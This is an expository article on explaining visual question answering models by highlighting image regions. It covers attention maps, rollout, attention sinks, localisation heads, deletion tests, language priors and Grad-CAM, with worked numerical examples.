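# Highlighting the image regions behind a visual question answering model's answers, and what the highlights show about its reasoning

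## Visual question answering models and what a highlighted region can claim

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task and released a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. A question usually concerns only part of the image. To answer "What colour is the mug next to the laptop?", a person needs to see the mug, the laptop and little else. Researchers have added many methods to existing VQA models to mark the part a model used. The mark, here called a highlight, may be a heatmap, a box, a mask or a crop. The baseline is the existing model whose answers someone wants to explain.

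Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018), in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*, give the common interpretation of one popular kind of heatmap, which is that it marks the regions that lead to the answer. Whether that interpretation is justified for a particular highlight depends partly on the baseline, because a method can only mark the units into which the baseline has already divided the image.

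### From image and question to answer

The older baselines divide the image into a grid. In the model that Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, describe, an image of 448 × 448 pixels passes through a convolutional network, which outputs a 14 × 14 grid of feature vectors $v_i$. A separate encoder turns the question into a vector $v_Q$. The model then scores every grid cell against the question:

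$$h_i = \tanh(W_I v_i + W_Q v_Q + b), \qquad p_i = \operatorname{softmax}_i(w^\top h_i)$$

The softmax makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to one. Each $p_i$ is an attention weight, which sets how much the vector $v_i$ contributes to the weighted sum $\sum_i p_i v_i$. The network adds this sum to the question vector, repeats the process with the new vector, and passes the result to a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of answers. For the VQA dataset, the list contains the 1,000 most frequent answers.

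Yang and colleagues match each cell to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. The match is approximate, because stacked convolutions mix information from around the square into the cell's vector. A heatmap from such a model has only 196 computed values, and any smooth contours come from enlarging it to the size of the photograph.

Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, replaced the grid with detected objects. In their model, Up-Down, an object detector proposes up to 100 boxes per image and averages the features inside each box into one vector. A recurrent network encodes the question, and attention assigns each box a weight. The model passes the weighted average of the box vectors and the question vector through separate learned layers, then multiplies the results element by element. The output layer gives each of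 3,129 candidate answers a score between 0 and 1. A single Up-Down model reached 63.2% accuracy on the VQA v2 validation set, compared with 59.4% for the best grid variant. A variant without attention, which averaged the whole image into one vector, reached 56.3%, so many correct answers did not depend on picking out a region.

An object detector's boxes have exact pixel coordinates, so they are easy to draw, but they overlap. One pixel of a mug may lie in a box around the mug, another around the desk and a third around a hand. A pixel heatmap therefore has to combine several weights, and deleting one box's vector leaves the mug in the others. An object that the detector missed can appear in the highlight only as part of a larger box.

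Most systems in use in 2025 and 2026 are generative vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also accept images. They cut each image into patches, encode it as tokens, and write their answer as text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a design in which a vision encoder computes features for small patches, a merger compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one visual token, and the language model processes these tokens together with the question. The visual token is the unit to highlight. The number of pixels it covers differs from model to model, judging by the token counts in *VTCBench* (2025) and, for Gemma 3, in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

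| Baseline | Unit to highlight | Units per image | Pixels per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network, 448 × 448 image | Grid cell | 196 | 32 × 32 |
| Up-Down | Detected box | Up to 100 | Varies, with overlaps |
| Qwen3-VL, 896 × 896 image | Visual token | 784 | 32 × 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 896 × 896 image | Visual token | 1,024 | 28 × 28 |
| Gemma 3, 896 × 896 image | Visual token | 256 | 56 × 56 |

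According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the number of tokens in the Qwen models also changes with image size in small steps, while InternVL, another open family, adds whole tiles at a time. Anyone drawing a token map back onto the photograph has to work out the grid for each image.

*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports that even correctly placed tokens over an object can carry information from outside the object's box, because the encoder has already exchanged information between patches. Image features may also enter the language model in more than one place. Qwen3-VL feeds visual tokens in at the input and adds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder at the language model's first three layers. Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue and supplied the edited version at only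 the input or only the later entries. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, 65–74% of the answers about the object changed when the edit entered at the input, and none changed when it entered later. In the original DeepStack model, whose design Qwen3-VL adapted, the pattern was reversed, with 5% changing at the input and 63% at the later entries. A highlighting method that inspects only the input tokens might therefore work reasonably well on one model and miss most of a region's influence on another. Editing the pixels before the encoder avoids this problem because the edit then reaches every entry.

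### The number that a highlight explains

Most highlighting methods explain a single number, the target score. For a classifier, the obvious choices are the probability of the predicted answer and its logit, the raw value before normalisation. These can give different highlights because a softmax normalises across all the answers. The probability of "red" falls whenever the logit of "blue" rises, so a region that only lowers the logit of "blue" will count as support for "red". Neither the logit of "red" nor its score in Up-Down, which scores each answer separately, depends on the logit of "blue" in this way.

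A VLM has no single answer score, because it writes the answer token by token. The standard replacement is the summed log-probability of the answer $a = (a_1, \dots, a_l)$, given the image $I$ and the question $Q$:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \log P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}; I, Q)$$

To compare the original image with an altered one, the experimenter feeds in the original answer both times and records each token's probability, so the text preceding each token stays the same. If the model wrote a new answer for the altered image, the two sums would be for different sentences.

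Most tokens in a full-sentence answer depend very little on the image. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a VLM that attributes a painting to Leonardo da Vinci in a full sentence. Blurring the image barely changes the probability of "was" and "by", which follow from grammar, or of the later pieces of the name, which follow from its beginning. For each token, they subtract the log-probability with a fully blurred image from the log-probability with the real one. They keep the tokens for which this difference is above a threshold, except the first token of the answer, so in "The mug is red" they would probably keep only "red". They then sum the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens.

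A third choice is the difference between the log probabilities of two answers. Du and colleagues use $\log p(\text{blue}) - \log p(\text{red})$ for their recoloured objects. Anything that multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, such as evidence that the answer should be a colour word, cancels out. For the mug, the difference between "red" and "blue" captures why the model answered red rather than blue. A region may affect that difference without affecting the difference between "red" and "brown".

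### Relevance, influence and role

Suppose that a model answers "red" to the question about the mug next to the laptop. The picture has four regions: A is that mug, B the laptop, C a second red mug elsewhere on the desk, and D a window. The model's attention weights are 0.45 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.10 for D. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the probabilities of "red" when some regions are missing:

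| Regions left in the image | Probability of "red" |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.80 |
| All but A | 0.70 |
| All but B | 0.75 |
| All but C | 0.78 |
| All but D | 0.80 |
| B and D (A and C removed) | 0.20 |
| A alone | 0.65 |
| A and B | 0.77 |
| C and D | 0.55 |

A highlight on A could support the claim that A is relevant, meaning that people who see the question and the picture would agree that A matters. A highlight's plausibility is how well it matches the regions that people consider relevant. The evidence region is the part of the image that annotators mark as needed for the answer, which here is A and presumably B, since the question mentions B. Plausibility can be judged by comparing the highlight with human judgment, without using the baseline. A separate detector that draws boxes around mugs would produce plausible highlights for this question without any connection to the model that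 answered it.

The claim that A influenced the answer is a different claim, about faithfulness, which is how well a highlight reflects what produced the model's answer. A region is necessary if removing it changes the answer or lowers the target score, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer from that region alone. Removing A lowers the score for "red" by 0.10, to 0.70, so A is necessary in the graded sense even though the answer stays the same. Removing C lowers the score by 0.02. Removing both lowers it by 0.60, five times the sum of the separate drops, because either red mug can support the answer when the other is removed. Tests that remove one region at a time will therefore understate the influence of both mugs.

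Region A alone is sufficient, since "red" at 0.65 is still more probable than all other answers combined. Regions C and D together are also sufficient, with "red" at 0.55, even though the picture with only those regions doesn't show the mug the question asks about.

The strongest claim is that the region played a specific part in the computation, for instance that the model located the laptop, selected the mug beside it and read off that mug's colour. This would fit the rise in probability from 0.65 to 0.77 when B is added to A. But so would a simpler procedure, in which the model reports the colour of any mug it finds and the laptop helps in some unrelated way, and this procedure explains the 0.55 better. Knowing that a region influenced the answer therefore doesn't tell us how the model used it. Xing and colleagues found examples of this gap when the VLM LLaVA-1.5 answered counting questions.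 Their heatmap sometimes highlighted the right objects when the count was wrong, and irrelevant regions when the count was right.

Visual grounding is an answer's reliance on the relevant parts of the image, so it requires both relevance and influence. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) require that the answer stay the same when the model receives only the relevant objects and change when it receives only the irrelevant ones. If A and B are the relevant regions, the mug example meets the first condition but fails the second. The second condition matters because an answer that stays the same when half the image is removed may not depend on the image.

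### Language priors

A model's language prior is the answer it would give from the wording of the question alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how effective such priors were on the original VQA dataset. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scored 87%. A model that received only the question reached 48.21% accuracy, compared with 60.36% for the best of the three tested models that also received the image. To reduce the effect of these priors, Goyal, Khot and colleagues paired each question, where possible, with a second, similar image that has a different answer, which produced VQA v2. When the question-only model was trained and tested on the balanced pairs, its accuracy fell only to 43.01%.

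Evidence on how much current VLMs rely on the image is mixed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. Four frontier systems, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy, though this ratio includes lucky guesses, which count for more when a question offers few options. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite with six smaller open-weight models, whose accuracy on ordinary questions about 540 images from public benchmarks fell from 40–69% with the image to 5–9% without it. The studies used different models and questions, so neither figure transfers to a new case, and someone who wants to explain a model's answers has to run the no-image check on that model and those questions.

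A model can also answer from its prior when the image contradicts it. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, collected images of rare but real situations, asked each model the question without the image, and counted how often it repeated its wrong answer when shown the image. GPT-5.5 did so in 26.01% of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B in 42.67%. The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates for everyday images are probably lower. The comparison is less informative when the answer given without the image is correct. *Mirage Probes* (2026) rightly treats agreement between the answers with and without the image as only a behavioural proxy, since a model may answer "yellow" for a banana from its prior in one run and from the pixels in the other.

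Language priors make highlights hard to interpret because many methods produce a map even when the answer came entirely from the question. Attention weights that sum to one over the regions, for example, must still favour some region or spread evenly. In the mug example, the probability of "red" is still 0.20 with both mugs removed. That probability could come from a prior about mugs or from B and D, and only a run with no image could separate the two.

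### The deletion test

The simplest way to test whether a highlighted region influenced the answer is to remove that region, ask the same question again and record the change in the target score. The experimenter then repeats the test with random regions of equal size. Blanking out any part of a photograph makes the image unusual, which may itself lower the score, so the result supports the highlight only if removing the highlighted region lowers the score more than removing random regions does.

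In the mug example, removing A lowers the probability of "red" by 0.10. Removing the other three regions one at a time lowers it by 0.05, 0.02 and 0, or about 0.02 on average, so A passes by roughly 0.08. This comparison ignores that the laptop and the window are larger than the mug. The model answers "red" every time, so an experimenter who recorded only whether the answer changed would have found no effect.

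## Highlights read from attention weights

Attention weights are the easiest source of a highlight because the baseline already computes them to produce its answer. Extracting them takes no training, no gradients and usually no second run. They show how the network weighted the image regions when it gathered information at one step, but not whether the answer depended on that step.

### From weights to a heatmap

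In the mug example, the weights were 0.45 for the mug A, 0.30 for the laptop B, 0.15 for the second mug C and 0.10 for the window D. Such weights come from a softmax over one score $s_i$ per region:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 1.50, 1.10, 0.41 and 0 have exponentials of about 4.5, 3.0, 1.5 and 1.0. These sum to 10, and dividing each by 10 gives the four weights. Adding 5 to every score would not change the weights, so they measure only how well the regions matched the question relative to one another, not whether any region matched it well.

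To draw the heatmap, the experimenter runs the model on the image and the question, saves the attention weights, arranges them row by row in image order, and enlarges the grid by interpolation. Most plotting code also rescales the values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. Nearly equal weights such as 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 then fill the whole colour range and can look as different as very unequal ones. A colour bar labelled with the raw weights prevents this misreading.

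Attention maps are fairly direct to interpret in early VQA models such as Stacked Attention Networks and Up-Down, where image information reaches the classifier only through the weighted sum of region vectors. A region with zero weight therefore contributes only what the image network has already mixed into the vectors of neighbouring regions. A large weight doesn't guarantee that a region strongly affects the answer, because its vector may contain little that the classifier uses. Stacked Attention Networks attend to the image more than once, so a figure that shows only the last map omits part of the image's contribution.

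### Choosing among a thousand maps

Each layer of a VLM contains several attention heads, units that compute their own separate weights. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the weights from one text position are

$$a^{\ell,h} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q^{\ell,h}\,(K^{\ell,h})^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $q$ is a query vector computed from that position, $K$ holds a key vector for every position it can attend to, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 maps for a single text position, and a ten-token answer multiplies that by ten. The experimenter has to choose the layers, the heads and the position to read from. Some newer models offer fewer maps. Qwen3.5-4B, which Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, studied, has only eight layers with ordinary attention, because its other layers compress the context into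 a fixed-size state.

The softmax in a VLM also covers the text. If a head gives only a tenth of its attention to the image, the mug's 0.45 share of the image attention is only 0.045 of the total. Rescaling the weights within the image hides how little attention the image received.

Averaging over all layers and heads avoids the choice, but Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found the averaged maps noisy and of little use for locating objects. Averaging also ignores the order of the layers. By the time a late layer attends to the laptop's token, that token may contain information from the mug. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to trace such indirect paths. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $A^{(\ell)}$, mixes in the identity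 matrix $I$ to represent the connection that carries each position's vector forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)} \tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(\ell)} + I\right)$$

In an example with invented weights, the input has three tokens in this order: A for the mug, B for the laptop and one for the end of the question. In layer 1, B gives 0.8 of its attention to A and 0.2 to itself, while the question token gives 0.2 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.6 to itself. In layer 2, the question token gives 0.1 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.2 to itself. In the layer 2 map alone, the laptop has seven times the mug's weight. Rollout, which averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix and then multiplies the layers together, gives A 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.25 and B 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.27. The two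 are close because much of the information the question token gets from B came from A.

Rollout relies on crude assumptions. It treats all heads as equally important, sets the unchanged share at exactly one half, and ignores both the content of the vectors and the processing between attention steps. It has a further problem in generative models, where each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Every multiplication therefore either leaves weight in place or moves it towards the start of the sequence. Over 32 layers, much of it will end up on the first few tokens, whatever the question.

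### Attention sinks

Some visual tokens receive large weights for reasons unrelated to the question. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) plotted attention maps for individual words in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found bright spots on irrelevant background in the same places for every word. In one photograph, the maps for "knife" and "cup" had the same bright spots.

Language models show the same pattern on tokens with little meaning, such as the marker that opens a sequence. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. A common explanation is that a head with nothing useful to gather must still distribute weights that sum to one, and learns to put them somewhere harmless. Kang and colleagues traced the visual version to extreme values in a few fixed dimensions of the token's internal vector $x$, the same dimensions as in the underlying language model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B these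 are dimensions 1415 and 2533. Their score divides the value in each such dimension by the vector's root mean square and takes the larger result:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{k \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}} \left|\, x_k \Big/ \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\textstyle\sum_{m=1}^{D} x_m^2}\, \right|$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of sink dimensions. Tokens that score 20 or more count as sinks. Removing the visual sinks did not significantly change the quality of the model's answers. These tokens receive high attention but have almost no influence on the answers, so a raw attention map can fail a deletion test at its brightest point.

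Anyone with access to the model's internal vectors can remove the attention sinks before drawing the map. A rougher check, which needs only the maps, is to ask an unrelated question about the same image and distrust any spot that stays bright.

### Heads that locate objects

The other study by Kang's group kept a handful of heads and discarded the rest. Kang and colleagues gave each model 1,000 pairs of an image and a phrase describing one object in it, and read the attention from the last text token. They first discarded heads that gave little attention to the image as a whole; for LLaVA-1.5-7B the threshold was a share of 0.24. They then measured how compact each remaining map was. Cells above the map's mean form connected clusters $C_1, \dots, C_N$, and the spatial entropy is

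$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the cluster's share of all the cells above the mean. A single cluster of twelve cells has an entropy of 0, and four clusters of three cells have an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The heads that most often ranked among the ten lowest became the "localization heads".

This selection uses no annotated boxes, and a head that puts all its attention on one sink token would also have an entropy of 0, so compactness alone can't show that a head finds the right object. When the heads were compared with annotated objects, those selected more often also overlapped more with the described object in every model tested, with a rank correlation above 0.7. Summing the smoothed maps of three heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a score of 86.5% for locating objects on the validation set of RefCOCO, a standard benchmark. Shikra-7B, a VLM trained to output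 boxes, scored 87.0%. These are strong results for plausibility, but they don't show whether LLaVA needs the three heads to answer questions.

### Attention to the evidence when the answer is wrong

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, selected whole layers, and used VQA data to do it. They took 100 questions about text in images, for which annotators had boxed the evidence region, and labelled every patch that overlapped a box as evidence. For each layer they averaged the heads and computed the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen evidence patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen other patch. A score of 50% corresponds to guessing. They kept the best tenth of the layers:

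| Model | Layers | Selected layers | Mean AUROC, all layers | Mean AUROC, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 14, 15, 17, 19 | 84.0% | 92.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 13–16 | 86.0% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18, 22, 24 | 80.1% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 49–53, 55, 56 | 73.1% | 88.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 65.4% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 35, 37, 40, 41, 47, 53, 58 | 69.0% | 84.7% |

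The best layers lie a third of the way through LLaVA-1.5-13B and more than three quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so neither a layer number nor a relative depth transfers from one model to another. Even with an AUROC of 92%, the highlights can be noisy. If 10 of an image's 576 patches are evidence, about 45 irrelevant patches will, on average, outrank a given evidence patch.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention in the first layer was almost uniform over the image. The next layers gave the image little attention overall, and from about layer 16 the attention to the image became sparse and concentrated on the evidence. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where attention in layers 0–10 mostly missed the annotated evidence and attention in the middle to later layers fell on it more reliably.

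Liu and colleagues then separated the questions each model answered correctly from those it got wrong. In both groups, the deeper layers gave the evidence more attention per token than the rest of the image. Their examples of errors include a refusal to answer although the evidence was visible, an answer naming something absent from the picture, and an answer that was only partly right. They conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it. However, the attention weights don't establish that the models perceive the evidence, because a model can attend strongly to a line of small print even when the token encodes the print too poorly to read. The weights show that the model gathered information from the right place, but not how good that information was.

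Their remedy was to feed the highlight back. They replaced isolated spikes with the local average, smoothed the map into a mask $\tilde{e}$ with values between 0 and 1, and darkened the image $I$ wherever attention was low:

$$\hat{I} = \left(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{e}\right) I, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Patches with no attention drop to half brightness, and fully attended patches stay unchanged. On four datasets of questions about documents, receipts, infographics and text in photographs, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, rising from 38.5% to 49.6%.

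Two details limit what this gain shows about attention. The prompt for the darkened images also included an instruction to use only words from the picture, which probably helps by itself on tasks that consist of copying text. A control prompt with only an instruction to focus on the evidence changed accuracy by less than a point, but its wording was different. More importantly, extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models used too much memory, so those four models received highlights made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They gained 5.8 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the four models that used their own highlights, so a highlight evidently doesn't have to come from the answering model to help it. The experiment supports the claim that deep-layer attention finds relevant regions, but it provides little evidence about what produced the original answers.

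### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who studied text models had argued about this gap years earlier. Their models were mostly recurrent networks with one attention layer, similar in structure to the early VQA models.

Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They found that the weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words. They also replaced the attention weights in a trained model while keeping the rest of it fixed. Shuffling the weights often changed the output very little, and a search usually found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction.

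Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), removed items from the attention-weighted sum by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the others. Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the model's output more than removing a random one. But when they removed items in order of attention weight, they often had to remove many before the model's decision changed, and ordering by gradients generally required fewer. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

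Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model learns its attention together with its other parts, so weights imposed afterwards on a single example don't correspond to any trained model. When they trained whole models to give the same predictions with different attention, the attention could diverge much less than the earlier search had suggested. A simpler model also performed better with weights taken from a trained model than with weights it learned itself, so the learned weights contained information about the task. They also objected to the standard of proof, since a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

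The mug example shows how both sides can be right. Swapping the weights of A and C, the two red mugs, may hardly change the weighted sum, so the model still answers "red". Jain and Wallace would count this against the original map. Yet that map correctly described which vectors the sum drew on, and the answer survived the swap only because the picture contained two red mugs. Attention is by construction an accurate description of one step in the computation, but showing that the answer needed region A requires an intervention.

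### Removing what attention marks

Masking the most attended image regions had its largest recent effect on a model with a module trained to attend. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) extended Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking so that it writes a sub-question, passes it to a small grounding module that gathers matching image features, and receives the result as extra tokens. They masked the regions the module attended to most and reran V\*, a benchmark that tests small details in high-resolution photographs. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5%, roughly the level of guessing. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%.

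So the model needed what was in those regions. It is less clear that it needed the module's attention, because masking the image removes the evidence from every path through the model, including the ordinary visual tokens. A separate object detector that found the same small objects would also pass this test. The mask's shape may also affect the result, because scattered random patches leave most objects partly visible, while the same number of adjacent patches can cover one completely.

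Park and colleagues provide similar but weaker evidence, using attention that had not been trained for this purpose. They removed the most attended visual tokens, measured how much less certain the model became, and used the change in a score for detecting wrong answers. With LLaVA-1.5, the score's AUROC was 77.8%, close to the 78.6% from masking the annotated evidence and above the 73.3% from random masking. But their masks were large, covering 60% of the patches in the examples they show.

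Wang and colleagues disabled attention heads in Qwen3.5-4B, a thinking model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. They ranked its 128 ordinary attention heads by how strongly each attended to annotated evidence on a separate set of questions, then set the output of the top four to zero. On V\* and two similar benchmarks, this lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than disabling four random heads from the same layers. The model's ability to answer therefore depends on heads that locate evidence. A companion test found that the model needs little of the image. On V\* and another benchmark, TreeBench, it answered 60.7% of questions correctly when it received only the image tokens inside the evidence box, 60.1% with all the tokens, and 38.0% with an equal area from elsewhere.

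These heads point at the evidence only some of the time. When the reasoning stated a visual fact, such as "the kite is blue", their attention favored the kite's region over an equal-sized background region by about 0.75 to 0.25. At the final answer token the preference was 0.50, which is chance, because the answer follows from facts the model has already written down. Their focus on the evidence also fell by a quarter from the start to the end of the reasoning. A highlight read from a thinking model's answer token will probably be uninformative even when the model used the right region.

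Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to strengthen this preference in the model, and it rose from 0.76 to 0.86 on a fixed set of solutions. The resulting model's accuracy was 0.9 points higher than that of a model trained the same way without the attention term. This is consistent with the heads having a causal role, though each version was trained only once.

There is no settled method for finding such heads. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) varied the method on Qwen3-VL-8B and compared the resulting sets of 100 heads. Sets found from two random halves of the same data shared 96–99 heads. Reading attention from a different text position left a median of only 49 in common, and changing the type of question left 55. They then blocked each set from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the correct option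 dropped on picture-recognition questions, subtracting the drop with an unrelated image. The net drop was 0.116 or 0.126, depending on the images used to find the heads, for sets found through requests such as "Find the truck" with attention read from the words of the request. Random sets from the same layers averaged about zero. Heads found from the last token of the prompt did no better than random ones, and neither did the 100 heads with the most attention to the image (−0.002).

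Their other test forced heads to attend to a chosen part of the image and measured whether the answer followed. No discovered set steered the answer better than its random controls, whose scores ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. With scores that varied, a study that compares its heads with only one random set could report a large success or a failure by chance. This risk is much smaller for blocking, where random sets all scored close to zero. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is therefore more credible than a steering result with a similar control would be, although they disabled the heads entirely, including any role those heads have in processing text.

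### Why the results disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because these studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues and the localisation-head study measured whether attention falls on annotated regions, and found that it often does. Kadir and Sonntag tested whether deleting a head's attention changes the model's answers, and for many heads it made no difference. A head can attend to the right mug without contributing to the answer, for instance because other heads have already gathered the same information.

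An attention map read from the last prompt token may show the right region but record a step that the answer doesn't need. Both overlap studies read the attention of that token and found the evidence there. But when Kadir and Sonntag blocked their most necessary heads at that token alone, it had no effect (0.000), while blocking them at the words of the question and the options had the full effect (0.140). In Qwen3-VL-8B, these heads evidently move image information into the question's own tokens first, and later steps collect it from there.

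Results also differ between models. Heads found from the last token were unnecessary in Qwen3-VL-8B but scored 0.223 in Qwen3.5-9B, against 0.060 for a random set. Training widens these differences. Zhu and colleagues rewarded their grounding module for matching the attention map of a separate vision-language model whenever the answer was correct, so the module's success on V\* is poor evidence about the attention of an unmodified baseline. For a baseline already in use, the relevant evidence is a deletion test on that model, with the layers, heads and text position fixed beforehand and many random regions as the control.

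## Highlights computed from gradients and relevance scores

A single run of a model produces the same attention maps for every possible answer. In the mug example, the weights of 0.45 for the mug and 0.30 for the laptop apply equally to the model's answer, "red", and to the rejected answer, "blue". A gradient makes the map specific to one answer by measuring how fast that answer's score changes when a feature inside the network changes slightly. Every deep learning library can compute gradients, because training uses the same calculation.

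### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take gradients at the last convolutional layer of a network, where the features describe objects and their parts but still have a position in the image. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ of that layer, and $y^c$ the logit of answer $c$. Backpropagation from $y^c$ gives one gradient for every channel and cell. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all $Z$ cells, which leaves one weight per channel:

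$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that more of this feature would raise the score. The method then adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Take a 2 × 2 grid with two channels. If the gradients of channel 1 in the four cells are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, its weight is their average, 0.5. Suppose that the gradients of channel 2 average −0.2. Then

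$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{bmatrix} - 0.2\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1&-0.2\\0.5&-0.6\end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Bilinear interpolation enlarges this map to the size of the photograph.

The bottom right cell had a total of −0.6, the strongest evidence against the answer in the image. The ReLU sets it to zero, so it looks the same as a cell that had no effect on the answer. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because they want only the regions that support the answer. When they removed it in a test of locating objects on the ImageNet dataset, the error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a reason to keep the ReLU when the goal is a plausible map, but someone investigating a wrong answer may also want to see the opposing evidence. Reversing the sign of the gradients shows that evidence. In the example,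 it gives 0.2 and 0.6 in the right-hand column and zeros in the left.

Averaging also loses information. The gradient of channel 1 was 0.8 in one cell and 0.2 in another, but averaging replaces both values with 0.5. Two cells with the same feature values therefore always get the same brightness, even if the later layers process the two positions very differently. For example, two identical red mugs would be equally bright whether the question was about the left one or the right one.

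### Attaching it to an existing VQA model

Grad-CAM doesn't require retraining the model or changing its architecture. The experimenter loads the trained model, switches off training-only randomness such as dropout, and registers a hook, a small function that saves the output of the last convolutional layer. After running the model on the image and question, they pick an answer, backpropagate from its logit to the saved layer, and compute the map. This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

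In many early VQA models, the image network does not take the question as input, so the feature maps $A^k$ are the same for every question about a photograph. The question affects the highlight only through the weights $\alpha_k^c$.

Models such as Up-Down offer no such grid, because they receive one feature vector $v_i$ per detected box. Here the experimenter takes the gradient for each box vector and multiplies it by the vector itself:

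$$r_i = \sum_d v_{i,d}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial v_{i,d}}$$

The gradient alone measures how sensitive the answer's score is to the box. The dot product of the gradient and the box's vector estimates how much the answer's score would fall if the vector became zero, assuming that the score changes linearly. For a vector of (2, 1) and a gradient of (0.3, −0.4), this relevance score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The gradients are not averaged across boxes, and relevance scores can be negative. HINT, a later training method, aligns gradient-based scores like these with regions that people marked.

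The result is one number per box, so overlapping boxes split the mug's influence between them. Many systems also run the detector once and store its features in a file. The gradient then stops at the box vectors, and producing a pixel map requires rebuilding the full pipeline.

### Grad-CAM on early VQA models

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the method on a VQA model without attention, which multiplies an image vector and a question vector element by element and chooses among 1,000 answers. For the question "What color is the firehydrant?", the map for "red" covered the red lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

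Grad-CAM's maps for a visual question answering model had a rank correlation of 0.60 with occlusion maps, which record how much the answer score changes when a patch covers each part of the image. The correlation was 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation, an older method that traces positive gradients back to individual pixels. Grad-CAM's result was early evidence that gradients could approximate the effects of covering parts of the image while using much less computation. But the agreement depends heavily on the model. For an image classifier, the correlations were only 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

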